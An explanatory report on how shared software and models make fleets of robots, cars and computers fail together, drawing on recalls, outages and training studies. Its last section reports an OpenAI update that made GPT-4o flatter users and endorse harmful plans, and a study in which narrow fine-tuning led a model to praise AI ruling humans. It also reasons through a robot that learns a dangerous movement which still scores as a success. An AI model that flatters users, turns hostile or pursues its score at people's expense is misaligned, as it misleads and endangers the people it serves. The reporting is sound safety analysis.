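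AI systems now write much of the world's new code, and their mistakes might be more or less varied than students'. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

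They also tested every possible group of three programs with a majority vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell by two thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds of the groups never failed. But the individual failure rates imply that if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged only about 0.3 failures, a reduction of more than 99.9%.

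Learned models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In another set, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same basic design gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. If robot models follow the same pattern, suppliers' errors could become more alike as their products improve.

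These percentages cannot replace *ρ* in the variance formula, because they measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, while *ρ* depends on how often both are wrong at the same time. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), who work for the reinsurer Munich Re and the equipment insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, measured something closer to *ρ* in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. They trained several kinds of model on the same photographs and found strong correlations between the errors of similar models. Two networks of a type common in machine vision often erred together, but their errors were only weakly related to those of other model types. The training sets were small, and the researchers did not try to make the models accurate, so the exact values may not apply to commercial robots. Still, a buyer who wants robots that fail independently should look for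 suppliers that use different methods.

Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a related pattern in nine commercial systems that classified text, images or speech between 2020 and 2022. The systems all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than their individual error rates would predict. When one system improved, it mostly improved on cases that its competitors already handled correctly, and the hardest cases remained hard for every system.

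Using several suppliers limits how many robots fail together, but it does not make their failures independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, whereas a fault in a single shared program would have affected every copy. Using several suppliers also does not protect against a fault in a chip or map service that they share.

### The case for sharing software

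Shared software spreads repairs as well as faults, which is a large benefit. When engineers correct a mistake that one robot made, an update can correct it in every robot in the fleet, including those that have not yet faced the same situation, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss does not improve other drivers.

Sharing software across a fleet can reduce average harm while making the worst case larger. Suppose a million robots with separately developed software average one failure a day in total. The owner moves them all to one program, and shared repairs remove 90% of these everyday failures, but each day there is now a one-in-ten-million chance that a bad update disables the whole fleet. Everyday failures fall to an average of 0.1 a day, and the risk of a mass failure adds another 0.1. The average has fallen by 80%, but a million robots could now fail on the worst day, up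 from a handful. Sharing would increase the average only if the daily chance of a mass failure were above nine in ten million.

The best available evidence on average harm comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about three instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury.

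For its own cars, Waymo's comparison uses the crash reports the company must file with NHTSA, and other researchers can download the data. For human drivers, it uses police records, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. The human figure for all injuries is also corrected for crashes nobody reported to the police, but the figure for serious injuries is not. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re. It also mentions analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

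The comparison suggests that a fleet with common software can be much safer on average than separate human drivers, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from shared repairs rather than better sensors or more cautious driving. It also reveals little about rare mass failures, because a fault that appears once in several billion miles would probably not have occurred yet. To match the police records, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car. If an update stopped all its cars in the road and they blocked ambulances, these figures would not include the patients who died waiting.

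## How one error in a model reaches many robots

The number of robots a shared fault affects at once depends on what triggers it. Robots may encounter the trigger one at a time as they work. A power cut may trigger the fault in every robot in a city within minutes, and the loss of a server may trigger it in all the robots that depend on that server. A fleet can also acquire a new error when recordings from a few robots change the model that all of them use.

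Most documented cases involve robotaxis, which drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel. US law requires companies to notify NHTSA of safety defects. Waymo's notices are unusually informative because the company owns all its cars and knows which software each one runs.

### Triggers that robots meet one at a time

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but drove on. The flood swept it away, but nobody was hurt, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

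The same day, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo wrote and the regulator, NHTSA, published. Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 cars. For a connected fleet, a recall is mainly a formal notice of a defect and a commitment to fix it, and the cars can often keep working in the meantime.

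The restrictions made cars less likely to encounter the conditions that triggered the fault, but the fault stayed in the software while engineers worked on a permanent repair. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restrictions had apparently not kept every car away from water.

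Waymo's cars also drove into freeway work zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. One passenger said his car sped up through the zone and police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

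NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which may have acted separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a work zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car might therefore detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, 38 days after the first listed incident. It began installing corrected software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

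Twelve of the 13 listed incidents happened on two days. Several cars probably came to the same closure, since a work zone stays in one place while traffic passes through it. Triggers scattered across a country can thus produce local clusters of failures. The people most at risk are those who stay near the trigger, in this case the road crews.

### Why Waymo listed every car as defective

The work-zone recall covered 3,871 cars. Thirteen incidents could have involved at most 0.34% of them, but Waymo estimated in its recall notice that 100% had the defect. News reports attributed that estimate to NHTSA. In its letter acknowledging the notice, NHTSA (2026) calls 3,871 only the "potential" number affected.

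Waymo identified the 3,871 recalled cars by their software and by whether they could drive on freeways without a driver. Copies of a program are identical, so any of these cars would probably have done the same thing in the same work zone with the same traffic around it. In a hardware recall, by contrast, a company might estimate that only 2% of a batch of brake hoses have cracks.

In the formulas for harm, *N* is therefore 3,871, not 13. The rarity of the incidents is accounted for in *λ*, the rate of harmful events. Nobody can calculate *λ* from the notice, because it does not say how long the cars spent on freeways. Even if it did, none of the 13 incidents is known to have injured anyone, so they would give a rate of dangerous behaviour, which is higher than the rate of harm.

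Incident counts are also minimum figures. When NHTSA investigated Waymo's behaviour around school buses in 2025, the cars were driving two million miles a week. The agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened without its knowledge, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

### Why repaired faults came back

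In autumn 2026, Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. The resulting recall covered 4,488 cars, apparently Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

California acted before Waymo filed that recall. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymo cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that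 it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country, and was still working on the fix at the end of November.

The DMV says the new incidents came after Waymo took corrective action over the May ones. In their statements, neither the DMV nor Waymo explains why the June repair was not enough. That repair made the cars better at recognizing work zones, gave work zones more priority over other hazards and had the cars slow down when they might be in one. But crews can close a lane with cones, barrels, signs, parked trucks or a line of patrol cars, and software that handles the arrangements its developers tested may fail on others. Waymo also keeps sending its cars new software, so a later release might have undone part of the repair.

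The incident counts cannot show whether the June repair helped. Waymo's notices list 13 incidents in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn, when the fleet was about 16% larger. If the cars drove many more freeway miles in autumn, the risk per mile could have fallen substantially even though the number of incidents hardly changed.

A repair is hard to check when the fault is rarely triggered. Suppose a fault causes one incident a week on average, at random times. A repair that does nothing would still be followed by an incident-free week 37% of the time, and by three in a row 5% of the time. Three incident-free weeks are fairly good evidence that the rate has fallen, but the company would need about 30 to show with the same confidence that it has fallen by at least 90%. If incidents came in clusters, the wait would be longer, because long gaps between incidents would be more common.

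Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, then moved off before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted the arm. The company, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, explained that a feature meant to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles could classify a waiting Waymo as an obstruction, and the car then drove on to clear the way. The recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, so the fault may well have arrived in an update.

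CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* puts the recall at 3,067 vehicles and reports that Waymo said it had repaired them by 17 November 2025. By 5 December, school districts had counted 20 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, the car passed the bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo said nobody had been injured.

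A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, the fault persisted for about four months after the announced repair, and perhaps longer where nobody was recording violations.

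Waymo's other recall in November 2026 concerned police hand signals. A car had followed an officer's directions at a junction, something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and the car had a collision. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The date of a recall can therefore be a poor guide to how long containment took, since the company may have repaired the cars before filing or may still have no repair afterwards.

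### One event that reaches a whole city

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stalled across the city. Nakamura (2026) writes in *100 Robotaxis Froze on a Chinese Highway at the Same Time* that they entered their "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe state, and pulled over to the curb. Elsewhere he writes that the fleet froze, which could mean that cars stopped in junctions, where they block far more traffic than at the curb. Waymo did not disclose how many cars stalled. It promised better emergency procedures, and California regulators opened a review.

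The cars may not have had a programming error in the usual sense. Stopping when the way ahead is unclear makes sense for one car at one broken traffic light. But if hundreds of cars follow the same rule at once, they can block the streets and send more requests than their remote helpers can answer.

A simple queue shows how such requests accumulate. The figures are invented, because neither Nakamura nor CBS News gives the number of requests or helpers in San Francisco. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and 40 helpers, and each request takes a helper one minute. On a normal day, each car needs help about once every 80 minutes. That makes about 10 requests a minute, so most helpers are free at any moment.

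Now the traffic lights go out, and each moving car asks for help every eight minutes. With all 800 cars moving, that would be 100 requests a minute, but the helpers can answer only 40. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest produce only 40 requests a minute. At that point, 320 cars are moving, 40 have a helper and 440 are waiting. The average wait is:

*Waiting time = cars waiting / requests answered per minute = 440 / 40 = 11 minutes*

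More than half the fleet is standing still, even though the helpers work as fast as they did before and no car has broken down. With 80 helpers, the wait would fall to about one minute, because 640 cars would be moving and only 80 waiting. If the company instead changed the software so that cars requested help half as often, 40 helpers could keep the wait to three minutes. But some of those requests prevent crashes, and a car that requests help less often has to make more decisions without it.

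A real queue could be worse than this calculation suggests. Stalled cars hold up moving ones, and some requests take much longer than a minute, especially if someone has to drive out to the car. Mobile-phone masts can also lose power, which would cut the connection between cars and helpers when the cars need it most.

A local event can stop only the cars in the area it affects. Waymo had more than 3,000 cars in ten US cities in early 2026, according to Nakamura, and a power cut in San Francisco does not turn off traffic lights in Phoenix. A fault in satellite navigation or in how software handles a certain date would not be limited to one area.

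### Losing a shared service

On the night of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic across Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Some stopped on elevated ring roads, with fast traffic on both sides and no exit for pedestrians. According to Nakamura, the cars' screens displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and passengers eventually climbed out into the traffic.

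Police confirmed that there were no injuries. The recorded cause was a "system failure", which does not identify the part that failed. Three days after the cars stopped, Baidu had issued no official statement, and the length of the stoppage was still unconfirmed. The number of cars is also somewhat uncertain, because police first reported "multiple" vehicles and the figure of more than 100 came from later media coverage.

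The loss of a shared service could explain why the cars stopped together in different parts of the city, and Nakamura mentions no outside event, such as a power cut, that might have stopped them. But Apollo Go had about 1,000 cars in Wuhan, and the failure of a service they all needed should have stopped more than a tenth of them. Perhaps the failure affected only one group of servers or one part of the mobile network, or perhaps the stopped cars shared a faulty software version instead. The case shows that many of one operator's robots can stop together, but it is weaker evidence about the cause.

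Nakamura estimates that about 130 people were stranded. He multiplies 100 cars by 1.2 to 1.4 passengers, which assumes every car was carrying someone. But robotaxis drive empty between trips, so the true number was probably lower, unless many more than 100 cars stopped.

How widely a service outage affects robots depends on what each robot can do without the service. A robotaxi may use its operator's servers to receive bookings, download map changes and reach a remote helper. If the car carries its own driving model, it could finish its current trip, or at least leave a fast road before stopping. If it needs a server's permission to continue, it has to stop wherever it is.

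Cars with identical time limits can all stop at once. Suppose every car stops after 30 seconds without a connection. A 29-second interruption would stop none of them, but a 31-second interruption would stop every car that lost its connection. When the service returns, the cars may all try to reconnect at once and overload it again. Different time limits would spread out the stops in a long interruption and let some cars keep driving through a short one. It would help more to make sure the cars could reach a safe place on their own.

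### Errors that robots learn from one another

Software errors usually spread from the maker to the robots. But when robots learn from shared experience, an error can begin with one robot and reach the others through the model. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October 2026, shows how such training works with 96 robots.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), all robots that do the same task share one vision-language-action model, although some may run an older version of it for a time. Experts first train the model with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practise by themselves, while people reset the workspace and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The model learns to imitate only the successes, and the failures determine which successes it trains on most.

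After a failed attempt, the system takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending about a third of a second before the attempt stopped. It searches successful recordings from the whole fleet for similar moments, comparing camera images and joint positions. It typically keeps the ten closest matches, extends each by a second at both ends, and raises the priority of the actions recorded in them. For action *i*, a short sequence of movements, the new priority is:

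*w*ᵢ (new) = *c* × *w*ᵢ (old) + *o*ᵢ

Here *c*, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the old priority that the system keeps. The overlap *o*ᵢ is 1 if the whole action lies within a matched passage, a fraction if only part of it does, and 0 if none does. The chance that training selects the action is its priority divided by the sum of all priorities. The updated model goes back to the robots, and their next attempts provide new successes and failures.

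Across the study's five tasks, each trained model succeeded in between 93.3% and 99.2% of 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. In a phone-packaging task, training with all 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, equivalent to a fall from 25 failures in 120 trials to two.

Faults in individual robots did not spread in the same way. During the 96-robot run, lost connections, low batteries, joints at their limits and similar problems affected 22 robots. A fault occurred every 22 minutes on average across the group, but the resulting downtime was only 1.3% of total robot time.

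The training system had several safeguards against such faults. Each robot's current attempt stayed at the robot site until it was complete and somebody had labelled it, so the system lost at most one attempt in a crash. The other robots did not have to wait for the failed one. When the system restarted a robot's program, it gave the new copy a new identity and discarded late messages meant for the old one.

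None of these barriers would keep a harmful habit out of the shared model, because the recordings could be complete and come from a robot that was working properly. The study did not test a harmful shared model. Its trials measured whether robots completed their tasks, and a robot can complete a task dangerously.

Suppose one robot packs phones faster by swinging its arm through a space where a worker sometimes reaches. No worker is there during training, and the person labelling the attempts marks them as successes because the phones are properly packed. The collection contains 10,000 recorded actions, each with a priority of 1, and 50 of them include the swing. At first, training selects one of those 50 actions 0.5% of the time.

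If other robots often fail at this stage of the task, the system may match their failures to the 50 actions again and again. After 20 full matches, with no loss of old priority (*c* = 1) and no change for the other actions, each of the 50 has a priority of 21. The swing's share of training is then:

*50 × 21 / (9,950 + 50 × 21) = 1,050 / 11,000 = 9.5%*

The updated model could make any of the 96 robots swing its arm this way, including robots that had never done so. A test of packing success would not reveal the danger, and the swing might even improve the score.

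This example requires several things to go wrong together. Most habits that come from one robot would be a small part of the training data, and the system eventually discards old recordings. A movement that spoils the task never becomes an example to imitate, so a dangerous accidental error is most likely to spread if it helps the robot succeed, or at least does not hinder it. An intruder could deliberately add recordings of dangerous movements that still complete the task. Labelling attempts for safety as well as success would keep out many of these recordings, provided the labellers could see the danger.

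The 96 robots also depended on six cloud servers, which calculated their movements and trained the model, and on the single network link to those servers. If that link had failed, all 96 would have stopped receiving new instructions, however well the system handled faults in individual robots.

### How many robots misbehaved

In each of Waymo's recalls, the known incidents numbered fewer than 1% of the cars with the fault, and they were spread over weeks or months. In Wuhan, about a tenth of the local fleet stopped in one night. When robots meet a fault's trigger at different times, the manufacturer has time to intervene before most of them meet it, although the fault can also go unnoticed for longer. To endanger hundreds of millions of people before anyone could react, a fault would almost certainly need a trigger that reached a very large fleet at once.

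For the recalls, the table counts incidents rather than cars, because one car may have been involved in more than one incident. It leaves out a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Federal agencies are investigating that collision separately from the recalls.

| Case | Robots with the fault | Robots that misbehaved | Duration | People hurt |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
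| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | at least 26 incidents | from August 2025; no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo | none reported by December 2025 |
| Waymo, flooded roads | 3,791 | at least 1 incident | first restrictions the same day; more flooding incidents in May 2026 | none in the April incident |
| Waymo, freeway work zones | 3,871 | at least 13 incidents | 38 days to the May restrictions; 79 days to full repair | none reported |
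| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 incidents | 40 days from first to last incident; no repair by 30 November 2026 | none reported |
| Waymo, police hand signals | 4,488 | at least 1 incident | start unknown; repaired by 6 November 2026 | one collision; injuries not stated |
| Waymo, San Francisco power cut | not disclosed | not disclosed | not stated | not stated |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan | unknown; about 1,000 cars in the city | over 100 | unconfirmed | none, according to police |
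| 96-robot study, local faults | no shared fault tested | 22 | 1.3% of total robot time | not stated |

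## When the safety update is itself the fault

The surest way for a trigger to reach a very large fleet at once is through an update from the maker, and safety updates carry particular risks. Makers hurry to release them because each day of delay leaves people exposed to the original danger. They also send them to every robot, including those whose owners decline new features. The new software can often override the robot's other programs, since a stop rule would be useless if the navigation program could overrule it. And because testers expect a safety update to reduce danger, they may check that it prevents the old accident without looking for new ones.

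Makers are often right to hurry a repair. Suppose a known fault injures two people a week, and the maker could test the repair for four more weeks. Waiting would allow eight more injuries. The delay would be worthwhile if the extra tests had a 1% chance of catching an error that would injure 1,000 people, because they would prevent ten injuries on average. If the error would injure only 100 people, the tests would prevent one injury on average, and the maker should release the repair immediately. But nobody knows these numbers beforehand.

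A safety update can go wrong in four main ways. A protective program can disable the machine it protects, a control update can remove a function, a safe state can be dangerous where the robot enters it, and training can teach a model something its makers did not intend.

### A protective program disables what it protects

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers a small file describing new patterns to look for. Computers that loaded it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that this affected about 8.5 million computers, under 1% of all Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes disrupted hospitals, airlines and other organisations.

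CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The file disabled an average of 109,000 computers a minute during those 78 minutes.

The underlying fault had been dormant for 142 days. A version of Falcon released in February 2024 could inspect messages between programs on the same computer, which some attackers misuse. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the feature's definition listed 21 values to compare, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as the pattern files accepted anything in the 21st position, because Falcon then did not need to read it. One of the July patterns required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read past the end of the list and caused a memory error. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of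 the operating system, where such an error stops the whole computer.

Several checks had failed to reveal the mismatch. The company's 12 automated test cases all accepted any value in the 21st position. The first patterns it sent to customers, one in March and three in April, also accepted any value there and worked as expected. The last check was a validator, a program that examines each file before release. It was built on the assumption that Falcon would receive 21 values, so it approved a pattern that needed all 21.

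CrowdStrike said it trusted the new patterns partly because earlier ones had worked. But those successes were almost no evidence about the 21st value, because none of the earlier patterns had made Falcon read it.

CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the pattern files, which the company classed as configuration data rather than code. It has since introduced staged releases for them too.

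Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon were online.

The file was a security update, meant to gather information about new methods of attack. It was a safety update only in the broad sense that attacks on a hospital's computers can endanger patients. A robot maker could make the same mistake with a program that checks every motor command for signs of tampering. If the program crashes and the robots cannot work without it, the whole fleet stops. Otherwise, the robots keep working without protection, perhaps without anyone noticing.

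### A control update removes a function

In October 2025, some Jeep Wrangler plug-in hybrids began losing drive power on the road after an over-the-air update to the telematics module, which connects the car to the maker's network. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the update could leave the module's communication with the hybrid controller incomplete, and the controller might then reset while the car was moving, with no warning to the driver.

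The recall covers 24,238 cars. FCA US, which makes Jeeps, found 235 customer, field and service records that might concern the fault, all dated 10 to 14 October. It opened an investigation on 14 October, the day American and Canadian regulators contacted it about owners' complaints. The company knew of no accidents or injuries. By 17 October it had prevented further losses of power by changing a setting on its servers, while engineers worked on a permanent repair.

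The Drive reports that the Jeep update was meant to patch the telematics system. It was not a safety update, but it became safety-critical because an error in a communications unit could reset the controller that drives the car. A robot maker that thoroughly tests only its "safety" software could miss such a fault.

Volvo's 2025 brake defect came from a safety update. The company had recalled cars in the United States because their rear-view cameras could fail while the driver was reversing, and NHTSA traces the brake defect to the over-the-air repair. The first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) identifies the faulty software as version 3.5.14 of the brake control module, released on 25 April 2025. Volvo did not explain in its notices why the camera repair included new brake software. It may have combined several changes in one release.

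The fault appeared only if the driver selected a mode in which the electric motor slows the car, then coasted downhill for at least 100 seconds without touching the brake. Pressing the brake pedal after that could leave the car with no braking at all. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 km in 100 seconds, so a test on a short or level track would not have revealed the fault. But a driver who coasts for that long is on a long hill, where losing the brakes is especially dangerous.

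Volvo received its first report of the symptom on 13 May, 18 days after the release. Its engineers reproduced the fault on 11 June, and the company warned owners the next day. On 16 June, it launched a recall with corrected software. It first estimated that 14,014 cars had the fault, then reduced the estimate to 11,469. In its amended notice, published by NHTSA, Volvo reported three accidents and no injuries. About 1,000 cars, or 9%, still lacked the repair on 15 July, 81 days after the faulty release.

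The largest of these cases concerns the Airbus A320 family. Its pilots steer through computers, which normally block commands that would take the aircraft beyond safe limits. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) credits such protections with helping to cut the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents by 90% compared with aircraft that lack computerised controls. But after some failures, the computers switch to a simpler mode called alternate law, which can remove some of these protections.

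L104 was a safety update to the software in the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. It kept the protections available after more kinds of failure. It also limited how far a pilot could raise the nose in alternate law, which delays a stall. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) says the update was meant to reduce the risk of losing control in flight.

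On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 on its way from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down in smooth air. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French air-accident investigation agency BEA, says the movement lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switch between elevator aileron computers (ELACs). The autopilot corrected it after the aircraft lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

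Airbus concluded that L104 was vulnerable to solar radiation when it ran on one type of ELAC. In the worst case, the elevators could move in a way that overloaded the aircraft's structure. The same type of computer did not have this weakness when it ran earlier software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) likewise describes "a susceptibility introduced by a software update".

Software could make a computer sensitive to radiation by failing to correct the errors that radiation causes. A high-energy particle can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in any computer, and this probably happens often at cruising altitude. Designers can prevent harm by taking a majority vote among several computers, or by storing three copies of important data so that the program can restore a damaged one. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), an engineer who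 has developed software for Airbus landing gear, suspects that L104 added functions without enough of these checks, but calls this a guess. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reported at the time of the grounding that investigators had reached no firm conclusions, and the American investigation was still open in May 2026.

On 28 November 2025, Airbus and EASA told airlines to replace L104 before each aircraft's next passenger flight. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* puts the number of affected aircraft at about 6,000 and the work at about three hours each. Those aircraft made up more than half of the roughly 11,300 A320-family aircraft in operation. Industry sources told The National (2025) that about two thirds of the affected aircraft needed only a return to earlier software, while hundreds might need new hardware. The rollback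 removed both the vulnerability and the protection that L104 had added.

If each of the 6,000 aircraft made four flights a day with 150 passengers, they carried 3.6 million passengers a day, or about 200 million in eight weeks. The number of different people would be smaller, because many passengers fly more than once. Some aircraft may also have received L104 later than others. Daniels calls the release recent, but Airbus was already describing L104 to airlines in 2024, so some aircraft may have used it for more than a year. On the mildest reading of the claim, a mistaken safety update may therefore already have endangered more than 100 million people, and conceivably hundreds of millions. If L104 caused the JetBlue incident, the update is known to have injured 22 people.

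| Update | Was it a safety update? | Machines with the fault | Known injuries | Response |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| CrowdStrike Falcon, 2024 | security update | about 8.5 million | no count in CrowdStrike's reports | withdrawn after 78 minutes |
| Jeep Wrangler 4xe, 2025 | no | 24,238 | none by 15 October | interim fix within a week of the first records |
| Volvo brakes, 2025 | yes | 11,469 | none in three accidents | recall 34 days after the first report |
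| Airbus A320 family, 2025 | yes | about 6,000 | 22, all minor | grounding order 29 days after the incident |

### A safe state that is dangerous in context

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her underneath and seriously injuring her.

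Cruise later explained in its recall notice that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was programmed to leave the traffic lane. Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. The car's motors, brakes and steering all worked, and it carried out the manoeuvre as programmed.

The right choice depends on two probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that somebody is seriously hurt if the car stays in the lane, and *b* the chance that a person is trapped under or against the car. If moving would seriously hurt a trapped person, and the two injuries are equally bad, the car should pull over only when *b* is smaller than *a*.

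Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is one in 1,000 on a busy street. After a flat tyre, *b* might be one in a million, so the car should pull over. After a collision with a pedestrian, *b* might be one in three, so the car should stay put. A car that can't tell these situations apart should normally stay put after any collision, because even a 1% chance that somebody is trapped is ten times the risk of waiting. But if the car has stopped on a railway crossing, *a* could be far above 1%, and staying put could kill everyone inside.

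The pull-over rule seems to have been part of Cruise's general design, and there is no public evidence that a safety update introduced it. It is relevant here because safety updates often change what a robot does when it detects a problem. Cruise responded with such an update, which made its cars stay still after more types of collision.

Suppose some humanoid robots have toppled over when their batteries failed, so their maker updates them to sit down slowly after a fault instead of standing still. The change would prevent injuries in most rooms, but it could cause them on a staircase or when a toddler is behind the robot. Testers might try thousands of battery failures on a flat laboratory floor without encountering either danger.

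### Training that teaches the wrong behaviour

Makers often train a model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A scoring mistake can therefore cause mistakes in everything the model does.

OpenAI reported a simple example in 2019. Its researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a programming error reversed the sign of the score. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write sexually explicit text, and its sentences stayed fluent. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the error only after the run had finished.

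A robot maker could make the same mistake with a force penalty. Suppose a robot earns ten points for folding the laundry and should lose five each time it bumps into somebody. If the penalty has the wrong sign, a robot that folds the laundry and bumps into two people scores 20 points instead of zero. Hitting people would then be the most effective way to gain points. Such a robot would probably fail its first test, because it would try to hit people in almost every situation. An error that appears only in some situations, or that looks like an improvement, is more likely to reach the fleet.

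OpenAI released an update of that second sort in April 2025. It made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans or mistaken beliefs. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company explained that several changes, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked helpful but together had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users. OpenAI released it even though some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong.

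Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week at the time. The update was meant to make the model more pleasant and useful rather than safer, and there is no reliable count of how many people, if any, it harmed. But it shows that one company can change how a learned model behaves towards this many people in a few days, though no robot fleet yet serves a comparable number.

Training can also change behaviour that its designers never meant to change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, using a narrow set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or praised the idea of AI ruling over humans in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This did not happen when the examples made clear that the user wanted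 insecure code for a computer security class. Other researchers produced similar effects in 2025 by training models on bad medical advice, and *Nature* published the original work in January 2026.

These experiments deliberately used bad examples, whereas a safety update would normally use good ones, so they are only indirect evidence that a well-meant update could have the same effect. Mislabelled data would be the most likely cause. If the people labelling a robot's recordings mark hundreds of rough movements as safe, the model might learn to be rough in other tasks as well as the recorded one.

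Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a vision-language-action model that controls a robot, so the size of this risk for robots is unknown. A robot's model might react differently because most of its training concerns movement, or its language component might respond much as a chatbot does.

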